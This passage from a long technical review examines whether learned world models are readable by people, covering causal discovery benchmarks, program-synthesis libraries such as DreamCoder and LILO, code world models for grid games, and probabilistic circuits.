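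*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) measured this damage for methods that trace a fault to its cause, using a physical device with 38 variables and 57 known causal links. When the researchers hid the variable at fault, one method's score fell from 100% to 50% and another's from 90% to 69%. A method designed for hidden causes stayed at about 87%.

Interventions can reveal much of the causal structure that observation leaves ambiguous. If someone sets the value of Y, only Z responds in the chain X → Y → Z, only X responds in the reverse chain X ← Y ← Z, and both respond in the fork X ← Y → Z. A single experiment can therefore distinguish all three graphs if someone can change Y and the effects are large enough to detect.

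### A benchmark solved by sorting

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data because then they know the true graph. In 2021, Reisach and colleagues found that many of these tests were much easier than they looked.

Suppose B equals A plus noise, and A and the noise each have a variance of 1, so B has a variance of 2. A least-squares score like the one in NOTEARS in effect adds the variance of the supposed cause to the unexplained variance of the supposed effect, and the lower score wins. The correct arrow, from A to B, scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the reverse scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the correct arrow wins. If somebody records A in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100. The correct arrow then scores 100 + 1 = 101 and the reverse scores 2 + 50 = 52, so the change of units makes the wrong arrow win.

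In typical simulations, each variable has variation passed on from its causes plus some of its own, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple program that sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to choose each one's parents from those before it. The program matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a similar method. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, the best-performing versions of both methods did far worse. Variance rose from start to end along more than 94% of the causal paths in the simulated graphs, but along only 57% in a real data set on proteins, where chance would give 50%.

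This criticism doesn't apply to PC or the usual form of GES, because their results don't depend on units of measurement. But it does mean that a high score on simulated data may be a poor guide to how far to trust a graph learned from real data.

### Test rigs, genes and company accounts

*The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, built so that researchers know what affects what. In the light tunnel, GES found the strong, linear effects of the lamp's colour settings on the sensors. It had trouble with the angles of two polarising filters, whose effects are nonlinear, and with some faint extra lights, as did a method that used interventions. In the wind tunnel, a method for time series did about as well as random guessing, even though the data suited it.

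Genes provide a larger test because biologists can suppress them one at a time and measure the others. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used two sets of about 163,000 cells, with interventions on 622 and 383 genes. Nobody knows the true graph, so one check was whether suppressing gene A changed gene B wherever a method's graph had an arrow from A to B. Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them. Sorting by variance ranked first on one data set and third on the other. Most methods couldn't handle all the genes at once, so the team ran them on smaller groups, which hid any common cause outside the group.

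*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) shows a large gap between results on simulated and real data. On ten simulated genes, the best method scored 0.92 out of 1. On real cancer cells, the study measured the overlap between two methods' graphs as the number of arrows they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. For 40 well-measured genes, the highest overlap was 28%, between two versions of the same method. For 221 genes, the highest was 4.8%. A reader could follow any one of these graphs but couldn't tell from it that another method had produced an almost entirely different one.

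The method that best matched the real interventions compared each gene's average activity with and without the intervention. It had an advantage because the checks measured much the same thing. It also can't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones, but its output was at least something the experimenters had observed.

Causal discovery has also struggled on business data. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) studied financial records with 71 kinds of action. Forty of these had too few instances to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. When the researchers ranked possible effects within each action, causal discovery methods recovered less than simple pairwise correlations did.

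Newer methods train a neural network on many simulated systems so that it can propose a graph for a new data set straight away. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such networks with older methods on 1,200 artificial systems and some tables of real data. No method was best in every case, and methods that did well on purely synthetic systems did not reliably do well on systems based on business processes, scientific formulas or real data. A pretrained network may also score well because its training included systems very similar to those in the test.

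### Asking a language model for the arrows

Language models can suggest the direction of causal links that the data leave open, because their training text includes facts such as that rain wets pavements. In *DMCD* (2026), a language model drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables, and statistical tests then check the draft against the data. *DMCD* looked for signs that the model had memorised the benchmark answers and found none.

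However, language models do sometimes memorise causal networks. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked a small model, GPT-5-nano, to list the links in five networks from memory. It reproduced Asia, a textbook network about lung disease, almost perfectly, but showed little or no memory of the other four. A good score on Asia is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model would do on a new problem. A larger model may well have memorised more.

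This approach relies entirely on the names of the variables, so it would fail if the names were meaningless. If a column labelled "rain" recorded the sprinkler, the model would produce arrows for rain with high confidence. Tests on the data might not catch the mistake, because equivalent graphs pass the same tests.

### A million variables

Ramsey and colleagues made GES fast enough for very large graphs. The largest they tested was a simulated graph with a million variables and a million links, so they could check the result. The search took 11 hours with only 1,000 samples and 120 processors. It found about 95% of the true links, and 94% of the links it reported were real, but about 17% of its arrowheads were wrong. About 60,000 of the reported links would therefore be false, and nobody could find them by reading, since a single pass at one second per link would take more than eleven days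 nonstop.

The same paper applied the method to a real brain scan with about 51,000 variables, each the activity of a voxel, a small block of the brain's surface layer. The search found 127,533 links. A reader can find each voxel's position, much as with RCN's edges, but can't tell from the position what that piece of brain does. Ramsey and colleagues also warn that voxels shift by millimetres between scans, even in the same person, so different scans will give quite different graphs. The method also assumes that there are no feedback loops or unrecorded common causes, but the brain has both.

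Sparsity makes such a graph easier to read. Raising the penalty c from 4 to 40 cut the brain graph to 6,013 links, 93% of which were also in the larger graph. A reader can therefore start with the best-supported links, although a missing arrow no longer means there is no effect. Sparsity also has to match the system being studied. According to *Causal Discovery for fMRI data*, the fast version of GES does worse on densely connected networks, and brains are densely connected.

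It helps more to query only the part of the graph around one variable. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once these are known, no other variable helps to predict it. The sprinkler's blanket contains the wet pavement and rain, which are what a person needs to understand explaining away. In the million-variable simulation, a search for one variable's blanket took 42.9 seconds instead of 11 hours. It found two of the variable's three links and added no false ones. A person can trace or edit one part of a large graph this way, but first has to know which variable to ask about.

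Combining variables into groups makes a graph smaller and easier to read. Ramsey and colleagues hoped to combine voxels into regions that stay the same between scans, and Sprengel and Velten mention methods that combine genes into modules with a shared function. However, an arrow between two regions doesn't show which voxels are involved. Groups chosen by an algorithm also lack names.

### How well people reason from graphs

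Even a small and correct graph can be hard to use. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people how a new student could best avoid gaining weight. Of those given no extra information, 88.8% chose the intended answer, a healthy diet, compared with 80.1% of those shown a simple causal diagram. In a second experiment, about diabetes, causal information helped people with no experience of the disease but made people with experience do worse.

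Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, tested larger diagrams. They wrote questions on twelve everyday topics, such as saving money or choosing a college, and drew a diagram with 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows for each. The table shows how often participants gave the intended answer in three experiments, each with 300 to 400 people.

| What people saw | Short diagrams | Highlighting | Extra variables |
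|---|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 59% | 66% | 54% |
| Full diagram | 60% | 65% | 59% |
| Relevant part only | 73% | – | 75% |
| Full diagram, relevant part highlighted | – | 81% | – |
| Relevant part plus two variables | – | – | 63% |

People did no better with the full diagram than with no diagram, even though the full diagram contained everything needed for the answer. Adding two irrelevant variables to a short diagram removed most of its benefit. Twelve variables is very few for a world model, so these results count against the idea that people can read a graph just because its parts have names and its arrows are visible.

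The good results for short and highlighted diagrams are harder to apply. The researchers knew the intended answer and showed participants the path to it, so the diagrams may have helped partly by hinting at the answer. A Markov blanket would be less selective, because it includes all of a variable's direct causes, not just the one that matters for the decision. The participants were also members of the public choosing what someone should do. Engineers tracing a fault in a model might do better, especially if they could query it.

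### When the variables are missing too

Nearly all these methods start with variables that people have already chosen, measured and named, as they had with the rain gauge. Researchers can test an arrow by changing the variable at its tail. Most successes use such variables because people have done the hardest part of the modelling before the algorithm starts.

A camera pointed at the garden records pixels, and no pixel stands for rain or the sprinkler. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related because the same object lights up or darkens both, so the objects are hidden common causes of the pixels. PC, GES and NOTEARS all assume that there are no hidden common causes. Run on the pixels, they would produce a graph of which patches tend to change together, and its arrows would not show what watering the lawn does.

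An algorithm therefore has to find the variables before it can connect them. *The Causal Chambers* reports a small test of this step using FastICA, which tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures and assumes the mixing is linear. FastICA recovered the lamp's three colour settings well from six light readings, because the relationship was nearly linear. Its estimates of the fan and hatch settings from air pressure readings were distorted. Its estimates from camera images had little relation to the true settings of the lamp and filters.

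FastICA is a simple method, and the researchers offered it only as a first baseline. They needed their records of how they had set the lamp and filters to see that it had failed. Without those records, they would have had a few unnamed columns of numbers, and PC or GES could still have drawn arrows between them.

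## Can people read the abstractions that program-learning systems invent?

PC and GES can only connect variables that somebody has supplied. Some other systems build their own concepts by combining simple commands into new functions, which they then use in larger programs. Program synthesis is the search for a program that meets a specification, such as a few inputs paired with the correct outputs. Library learning also adds useful functions to the language used in the search. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the best-known system of this kind, calls programs "richly human-interpretable" by design. This is plausible for commands that people wrote, but it may not hold for functions that a system has invented.

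### Programs built from parts that people chose

The two examples that xuan gave of readable learned programs both use parts that people designed. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published Bayesian program learning, a method that learns a new handwritten character from a single picture. It represents a character as a sequence of pen strokes, and each stroke as a sequence of shorter movements. A new stroke starts either independently or at some point on an earlier one. The algorithm searches for the most probable way the picture was drawn. For a T, it might find a horizontal stroke and then a vertical one that starts halfway along it. The algorithm learned the short movements from other alphabets, but a reader still knows what they are because the model has a fixed place for them.

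Saad and colleagues published the time-series method in 2019. Its grammar has rules for adding building blocks, multiplying them or switching from one to another at some date. The algorithm samples many programs from the posterior, and a person can count how many contain a repeating cycle. If 90 out of 100 do, the estimated probability that the series is periodic is about 90%. Neither system can invent a new kind of part.

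### How DreamCoder grows a library

DreamCoder starts with a few general commands and typically 100 to 200 tasks. It then repeats three phases.

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network estimates from each task's examples which commands a solution is likely to use, and DreamCoder tries candidates in order of probability. It keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. It looks for code that the solutions have in common and turns the most useful fragments into new functions.
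3. It trains the neural network, half on tasks it has already solved and half on new ones that it generates by running random programs from the library.

Shared code can be hard to find. In one example, the first task is to double every number in a list and the second is to subtract one from every number. The initial solutions have little visible overlap. There are about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting them within DreamCoder's limits, and in one of these both programs contain the fragment "apply some operation to every item", which programmers call "map".

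New functions make the search feasible by shortening programs. The number of candidate programs is roughly bᵈ, where d is the length of the program and b is the number of likely choices at each step. A program of 32 steps with 10 likely choices at each has 10³² candidates. If a larger library shortens the program to 5 steps but raises the choices at each to 30, there are only about 24 million.

The numbers of choices are invented, but the 32 and the 5 come from DreamCoder's program for sorting a list. The system first learned to filter a list, then to find its largest number, and then to find its n-th largest number. With these functions, sorting took five calls. The same program written in the original commands has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take over 10⁷² years. The short version is also much easier for people to read, because once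 they have checked the function for the n-th largest number, they don't need to reread its code.

DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. It also found formulas for 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples, after building functions for vector operations.

### The compression rule ignores meaning

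DreamCoder adds a function if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together. A later system, LILO, uses a similar rule. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, write it as choosing the function f that minimises

|f| + Σ |π rewritten with f|

where the sum runs over all solved programs π and the bars stand for length. Suppose a fragment of 12 symbols occurs ten times. Written out in full each time, it costs 120 symbols. Defined once and called by a one-symbol name, it costs about 12 + 10 = 22. If each call also needs two arguments, the total is 12 + 30 = 42, which is still a large saving. A fragment that occurs only once isn't worth defining, because 12 + 1 is more than 12.

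Under this rule, the savings from a fragment depend only on its length and frequency. A fragment that draws a square saves 98 symbols, but a fragment of the same length that finishes one square and starts the next saves just as many if it occurs as often. Whether compression produces meaningful functions therefore depends on the tasks. If people design tasks about squares and staircases, functions that draw those shapes will probably save the most.

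DreamCoder's libraries fit this explanation. From a set of drawings, it learned functions for polygons, circles and spirals, the same families of shapes as in the drawings, and one that repeats any drawing around a centre. From towers of toy blocks, it learned functions for arches, staircases and bridges. The researchers supplied these names, since DreamCoder doesn't name its functions. Ellis and colleagues call the libraries "naturally interpretable", based on their own inspection rather than a test with other readers. Grand and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, who also worked on DreamCoder, wrote that its libraries are not necessarily interpretable, and that deciphering them takes knowledge of both the subject and lambda calculus, the notation the programs use.

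### Names from a language model

xuan had hoped that language models could name learned code, and LILO puts this into practice. One language model helps to solve the tasks, and a compression algorithm extracts new functions with names like fn_42. Another language model then receives each function with some examples of its use, and writes a name and a description. For instance, the compression algorithm extracted this pattern from programs that edit text:

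```
(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))
```

The language model named it "vowel_regex", a regex being a pattern for matching text. Later functions used "not vowel_regex" for consonants.

Grand and colleagues measured how the names affected the language model that writes the programs. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Task | No library | Unnamed functions | Named functions |
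|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 76.1 | 53.2 | 62.9 |
| Questions about scenes | 88.7 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| Drawing | 32.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Unnamed functions made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. Names made up for less than half of the loss in text editing, most of it in questions about scenes and none of it in drawing. The complete system, which also searches systematically, did better, scoring 77.1% in text editing, 96.8% in questions about scenes and 49.0% in drawing, though its results in text editing and drawing varied a lot between runs. So names can help a language model use a function. They may well help people too, but Grand and colleagues did not measure that.

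Some of the names and descriptions are wrong.

| Function | The language model's description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| double_length_loop_move_rotate | Doubles the length of the movement at each step | Draws a polygon whose sides are all 2 units long |
| filter_objects_by_material | Returns the objects with the specified material | Returns the metal objects |
| split_fullstring | Splits text at periods | Splits text into single characters |
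| pen_forward_rotate_move_pen_forward_rotate | Makes a second turn half as large as the first | Always makes a half-turn the second time |

Grand and colleagues discuss the first mistake, and the others appear in the libraries they published. The mistake about periods arose because the code uses "." to stand for any letter, and it appears in the descriptions of six of the ten text-editing functions. The language model takes its earlier descriptions as input when it writes the next one, so a mistake easily spreads.

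The last function in the table has no obvious English name, and the one it received just repeats the code. The instructions allowed the language model to leave a function unnamed if it couldn't find a good name, but it named every function. This makes McDermott's warning about wishful mnemonics more pressing, because someone who sees "filter_objects_by_material" may not bother to read the code, as they would have to with fn_60. "Vowel" was easy to name because English already had the word, but Byrnes had doubted that automatic naming would scale, and asked how anyone would put English labels on the intuitions behind Ed Witten's mathematics.

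### World models written as code

As language models improved, researchers began to have them write a whole world model as a program. In WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes Python code that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It revises the code when a prediction is wrong, and a planner uses the code to look for a good sequence of actions. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) tested WorldCoder with a recent language model, GPT-6 Luna, on six tasks in a grid world with keys, doors and boxes. WorldCoder mastered four, eventually using 27% to 59% more actions than necessary. On the fifth, its planner found no solution within the 24-hour computing limit.

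PoE-World (2025) divides the model into many small programs, called experts, and multiplies their predictions:

P(next state) ∝ ∏ pᵢ(next state)^wᵢ

Here pᵢ is the prediction of expert i and wᵢ is its weight. A person may be able to read each expert quickly, but the overall prediction depends on every expert that applies and on the weights.

Board games are a simpler case because people have already written down the rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes how Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn such rules into Python. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated this for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and the programs predicted all the test moves correctly. A standard search algorithm using the Connect Four program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing its moves directly. But as the paper's title implies, a program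 that passes such a test may still not be good enough to win with.

A language model can also write a new probabilistic program for each question. Wong and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* for short stories about sports contests. The programs' answers matched people's judgments better than the language model's own answers did. This result doesn't show whether people could read the programs.

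*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) gives an example of code that is readable but wrong. Bai and Xiong used six existing methods, including WorldCoder and PoE-World, each with three language models, to write programs that model a robot arm with two joints. Every program moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, instead of calculating its position from the angles of the joints.

Such a mistake is hard to notice one step at a time. For example, suppose a simpler arm, rigid and 1 metre long, turns by 0.05 radians (about 3°) per step. A program that moves the tip 5 centimetres in a straight line each step is off by about 1 millimetre after one step but by 49 centimetres after 20. Anyone who knows some geometry could spot the mistake in the code.

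With two of the three language models, WorldCoder's programs got the arm to its target in only 13% of trials, compared with 16% for a program that predicted that nothing would ever move. In Bai and Xiong's own system, a language model proposes six different programs, each with a one-line hypothesis and at most 12 named constants. The system fits the constants numerically and keeps the program that predicts best over several steps. After further revisions, it succeeded in every trial with the arm. Comparing the two systems is a little unfair to WorldCoder, which learned from fewer recordings.

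### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a language model maintained a Python model of each game, checked it against everything it had observed and regularly simplified it. With GPT-5.5, the system completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%.

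OPINE-World, the system that Courtis and colleagues built, adds notes in plain English and a record of how consistently each action affects each type of object. With GPT-5.5, it completed 21 games and scored 84%. In one game, clicking on a cell changes its colour, and the player has to make every cell match a pattern. The program for this game includes the following:

```
def satisfied(c, state):
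    return color(c, state) == required_color(c, state)
```

Someone who had never seen the game could work out part of its goal from these two lines. They are much clearer than the sprinkler program after its variables became v7 and v2.

Courtis and colleagues also used one demanding game to test different ways of organising the code. In one version, the language model had to put the rules for each type of object in a separate section. Many programmers would like this arrangement, but these programs were the worst at predicting changes they had not been given. Many rules involved several objects and didn't belong to any one of them. The best programs kept a separate record for each object but handled interactions together.

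The same study included a version of the editing test, in which the researchers changed one rule of the game and counted how much code the language model rewrote. The best programs needed the fewest changes. But the language model did the editing, so we can't tell from this whether a person could have done it.

### Knowledge that stays in the language model

A world model written as code may contain only part of what the agent uses to make decisions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared agents that had to keep a runnable program with agents that only had to keep written notes. Both could run short pieces of code. With GPT-5.5, the agents with notes scored higher at both settings (59% against 51%, and 73% against 70%). With the weaker GPT-5.4, the program helped at one setting and made little difference at the other.

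Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting. The agent that kept notes completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. An agent that also kept a program and checked it against past observations scored slightly higher, 98.8% against 96.0%, but used more than three times as much compute. So the program was not essential for playing well. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, so the model may have learned something about them in training, and that knowledge would not necessarily appear in the program.

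The agents also did not have to act on their programs. In Rodionov's main comparison, they were told to plan with the code, but this was not enforced. A person could therefore understand the program and still be wrong about why the agent moved left. The same problem arises in *Tycho* (2026), another system for these games. The paper calls such programs "directly inspectable and editable", but the system lets the agent decide whether to use one. To make the program a reliable guide to the agent's behaviour, designers would have to make every action come from it.

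The program also doesn't show why the language model chose it. The vowel function lists five letters. A blind search for that list would have about 12 million combinations to try (26⁵), but the language model had already learned from human text that these letters belong together. A person can't tell from the function what the language model would try next, for example if the words were in Finnish.

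Researchers can get some of this knowledge written down. Bai and Xiong had the language model list 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before it received any data. A person can read all 24 entries, and with one language model, the list raised the success rate with the robot arm from 16% to 84%. OPINE-World's notes record open questions, rejected explanations and the evidence for current ones. Without these notes, the agent needed more actions and more computation for each level it completed.

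But notes can be as misleading as names. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied a language model playing a game in which a key has to match a goal in shape, colour and orientation, and special tiles change the key. At the start of the third level, the model mentioned the new colour tile in all four recorded plays, once calling it a "color wheel". In three of those plays, it then went to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. In another play, it wrote that it had collected a white plus sign, which was really a tile that turns the key. It reached the goal anyway, because the goal would have opened under either explanation, and corrected the mistake only later.

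### Tests, types and traces

People can check the names by running the code. One of LILO's mistakes is visible from the type signature alone, which lists the kinds of data a function takes and returns. "filter_objects_by_material" takes only a list of objects and returns a list of objects. It can't return objects of "the specified material" because no material is passed in.

An execution trace, a record of each step as a program runs, can reveal that a function's name is misleading. When "double_length_loop_move_rotate" is used to draw a pentagon, the trace shows five movements of 2 units each, with no doubling. *Code World Model* (2026) describes a language model that FAIR, Meta's AI laboratory, trained on such traces to predict what code will do. This training might lead to better descriptions, but running the code is a more reliable way to find out what it does.

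Tests can cover many cases automatically. Rodionov's verifier replays every recorded action and requires the program to reproduce all 4,096 cells of the resulting screen. If the program can't generate some detail from its rules, the language model may patch it in by hand, but the verifier reports each patch as a warning, so a reader knows where the explanation is incomplete. An earlier version of the agent had a tool that compared prediction and outcome after every move and stopped at the first difference.

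Passing these tests shows only that the program fits what has happened so far. If the player has never pushed a block against a wall, a program that lets blocks move through walls will still pass. Bai and Xiong tried to address this by testing their collision code on invented scenes, for example to check that solid objects don't overlap. They found that even code that passed was useful only if the recordings included the kind of event it described.

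Asking a language model to be careful is a poor substitute for telling it what it missed. In one experiment by Aioanei and colleagues, the model had copied one cell of a pattern wrongly. When the researchers advised it to check its work, none of its 16 replies matched the next step of a successful play. When they told it the fact it had missed, eight did.

These tests don't check whether the names are accurate. To check a name, a person has to use the description to predict what the function will return, then compare that with what it does return. For example, if "split_fullstring" splits text at periods, it should return "cat" in one piece, but it returns "c", "a" and "t".

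### Pixels or symbols?

Many of these programs started from data that somebody had already divided into objects. LILO's questions about scenes came with a list of objects and their colours, shapes and materials, and WorldCoder was also given objects and their properties. DreamCoder worked from pictures in its drawing tasks, but people had supplied the commands for moving the pen.

The agents for ARC-AGI-3 come closer to learning from pixels. OPINE-World's language model writes its own code for grouping coloured cells into objects, and revises it when predictions fail. But the screens are much cleaner than photographs, because cells of the same colour are identical. The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Courtis and colleagues write that random or continuous worlds would require significant extensions.

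Bai and Xiong's system can work from colour images of four simulated tasks. It finds the objects by their colours and, in one task, with a small neural network that estimates positions. It then records each object's category, position and orientation in a format that the researchers designed. Using only images, the system succeeded in 87.6% of trials, compared with 85.8% for LeWM, a neural world model that learns from pixels. When a general vision-language model processed the images instead, it could identify the objects and their relations but not their exact coordinates. The program's laws of motion were readable in all these cases, but they described objects and quantities that people had chosen in advance.

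## Does exact inference make a probabilistic circuit understandable?

People can check a program by running it, and they can check a probabilistic model by computing what it implies about a particular case. This computation, called inference, can be far too slow in a general Bayesian network. A probabilistic circuit is a model whose form guarantees fast, exact answers to many such questions. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes circuits as a hybrid of graphical models and neural networks. A circuit gives the joint probability of all its variables, as a graphical model does, but takes only one or a few passes to evaluate, as a neural network does. This makes a circuit easy to query, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can understand its parts.

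### Sums, products and two conditions

A circuit has three kinds of node. A leaf gives the probability of one variable's value. A product node multiplies the results of its children, the nodes that feed into it, and so treats them as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children, and so mixes them. In a small example, one sum node mixes two components, each with a leaf for X and a leaf for Y:

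| Component | Weight | Probability of X | Probability of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The probability that X and Y are both true is

P(X and Y) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.432 + 0.024 = 0.456

To get the probability of X alone, the computer sets both Y leaves to 1, because Y is certain to be either true or false, and repeats the calculation:

P(X) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.62

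Dividing the two results gives P(Y given X) = 0.456/0.62, or about 0.74. Without evidence, the probability of Y is 0.6. X is therefore evidence for Y, although the two are independent within each component.

Setting leaves to 1 works only if the circuit is decomposable and smooth. A circuit is decomposable if the children of each product node have no variables in common. If a product node multiplied two leaves for Y, each giving 0.8 for true and 0.2 for false, the correct total would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, but setting both leaves to 1 would give 1. A circuit is smooth if all the children of each sum node cover the same variables. If component 2 had no leaf for Y, adding the cases "Y true" and "Y false" would count that component twice, and the probabilities would total 1.4.

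*Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) explains that when both conditions hold, the time needed to compute any marginal or conditional probability grows only in proportion to the circuit's size. A marginal probability is the probability of some variables ignoring the rest, like P(X) above.

### The variable that nobody named

Every sum node has an implicit latent variable. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) illustrate this with a circuit of the same shape as the example. They add a variable Z that records which component produced the data. If X is true, the probability that Z is 1 is 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87.

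Suppose X means that a light is on in a house and Y means that a car is in the drive. A reader might well call Z "somebody is home". The circuit doesn't contain that name, and exchanging the two components would change no answer, as with the two groups of birds. But another circuit gives the same answers with quite different components:

| Component | Weight | Probability of X | Probability of Y |
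|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.379 |

Apart from rounding, both circuits give the same probability for every combination of X and Y, but in this one Z only records whether the light is on. Nobody could tell the circuits apart by querying X and Y. Data on more variables can rule out many such alternatives, but the name still has to come from outside the circuit.

The difference matters when someone edits the circuit, because predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing the circuit's parts as well as its answers. Raising the first weight to 0.8 in the original circuit, or to 0.76 in the alternative, makes the probability of X 0.76 in both. But the probability of Y rises from 0.6 to 0.70 in the original and only to 0.65 in the alternative.

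Large circuits have many layers of sum nodes, whose latent variables are nested. Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022), in *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*, note that the meaning of these variables depends heavily on the circuit's structure and parameters. The leaves are easier to name if the data have named columns, as in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), where a neural network estimates a set of attributes and a circuit predicts the class from them. But the attributes' names don't explain what the sum nodes above them represent.

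### From 2011 to half a million hidden states

Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos introduced sum-product networks, an influential early kind of circuit, in 2011. By 2022, researchers could train circuits with over 100 million parameters, but the larger ones hardly predicted any better. Liu and colleagues addressed this with latent variable distillation, which takes values for the latent variables from a neural network. For text, they used a hidden Markov model, a circuit with one hidden state for each position in a sequence, and trained it as follows:

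1. BERT, a neural language model, converts the end of each training passage, from a given position onwards, into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into as many groups as the circuit has hidden states.
3. The number of the group becomes the value of the hidden state at that position.
4. The circuit learns from the text together with these values, and then from the text alone.

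For images, a different neural network did the same job for small patches. A circuit with about 25 million parameters then outperformed an older type of circuit with about 400 million on 32-by-32-pixel images.

Liu and colleagues also show patches from four randomly chosen groups and judge that the groups clearly capture what is in the patches. People can inspect such groups, much as they inspected the top words of topics. But each group is identified only by a number, and the reason two passages are in the same group lies in BERT's weights. The last training step can also change what a hidden state responds to.

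*Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the large tables of weights in circuits with a more compact form, which made it possible to train a text model with 524,288 hidden states. The table compares these circuits with the best earlier circuit and the best neural network in each test. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Earlier circuit | New circuit | Neural network |
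|---|---|---|---|
| Text by character (bits per character) | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| Text by word or word fragment (perplexity) | 321 | 190 | 40 |
| Small pictures (bits per colour value) | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |

A perplexity of 190 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 190 equally likely next words. The new circuits are a clear improvement, but they trail the neural networks, which were research models rather than today's large language models. The 2022 circuits' score of 4.38 on pictures looks closer to the neural networks' scores but isn't directly comparable with them, because Zhang and colleagues list it under a colour conversion that loses some information.

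Zhang and colleagues could also ignore up to 90% of a text model's hidden states during a calculation without losing much accuracy. This would help a reader, but a tenth of 524,288 hidden states is still over 52,000.

*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why circuits do worse than neural networks on language. A circuit predicts the next word by averaging a limited set of distributions, so it has trouble giving one word nearly all the probability. Its layout also fixes the order in which it combines variables, while a Transformer, the usual design for a language model, can combine different words for each input. On artificial sequences, the error score was 3.02 for a Transformer, 3.16 for a circuit whose layout matched the data, and 6.28 for a circuit with the wrong layout. A fixed layout should make a circuit easier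 to trace, since a person can look up where any two variables are combined, but it makes the circuit less accurate on varied data.

Meaningful groups may not be necessary for good predictions. Shao and Liu found that circuits with a suitable random starting point outperformed distilled ones at five of seven sizes. They also followed one latent variable with 256 states during training, and only 48% of the images kept the same most probable state between steps 400 and 800. Many names given to the states at step 400 might therefore have been wrong by step 800.

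Some models with a simple description can't be written as small circuits. *Continuous Noisy-Loop Models* (Le, 2026) describes a square grid where each point has a hidden value of plus or minus. A noisy sensor between each pair of neighbouring points measures whether their values match. The number of mismatches around any small square must be even, so three readings help to predict the fourth. The paper gives a fast, exact method for answering queries about the sensors. However, the number of nodes a circuit needs to approximate this model well grows exponentially with the grid's side length, unless a single leaf covers nearly all the sensors. Converting a model into a circuit can therefore make it much harder to read.

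### Which questions are easy to answer?

A person who wants an explanation usually asks for more than a probability. Several natural questions are hard even when marginal probabilities are cheap.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| How probable is X? | One pass |
| How probable is Y, given X? | Two passes |
| Which complete state of all the variables is the most probable? | NP-hard for circuits in general |
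| How likely is a decision to stay the same once the missing facts are known? | NP-hard even for very simple models |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision? | NP-hard even for decision trees |

Finding the most probable state is hard because several components can contribute to the same state. Suppose a component with weight 0.4 always produces state A, and two components with weight 0.3 each always produce state B. Following the heaviest branch leads to A, but B is more probable, at 0.6. *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Conaty, Mauá and de Campos, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-hard even in trees of height two.

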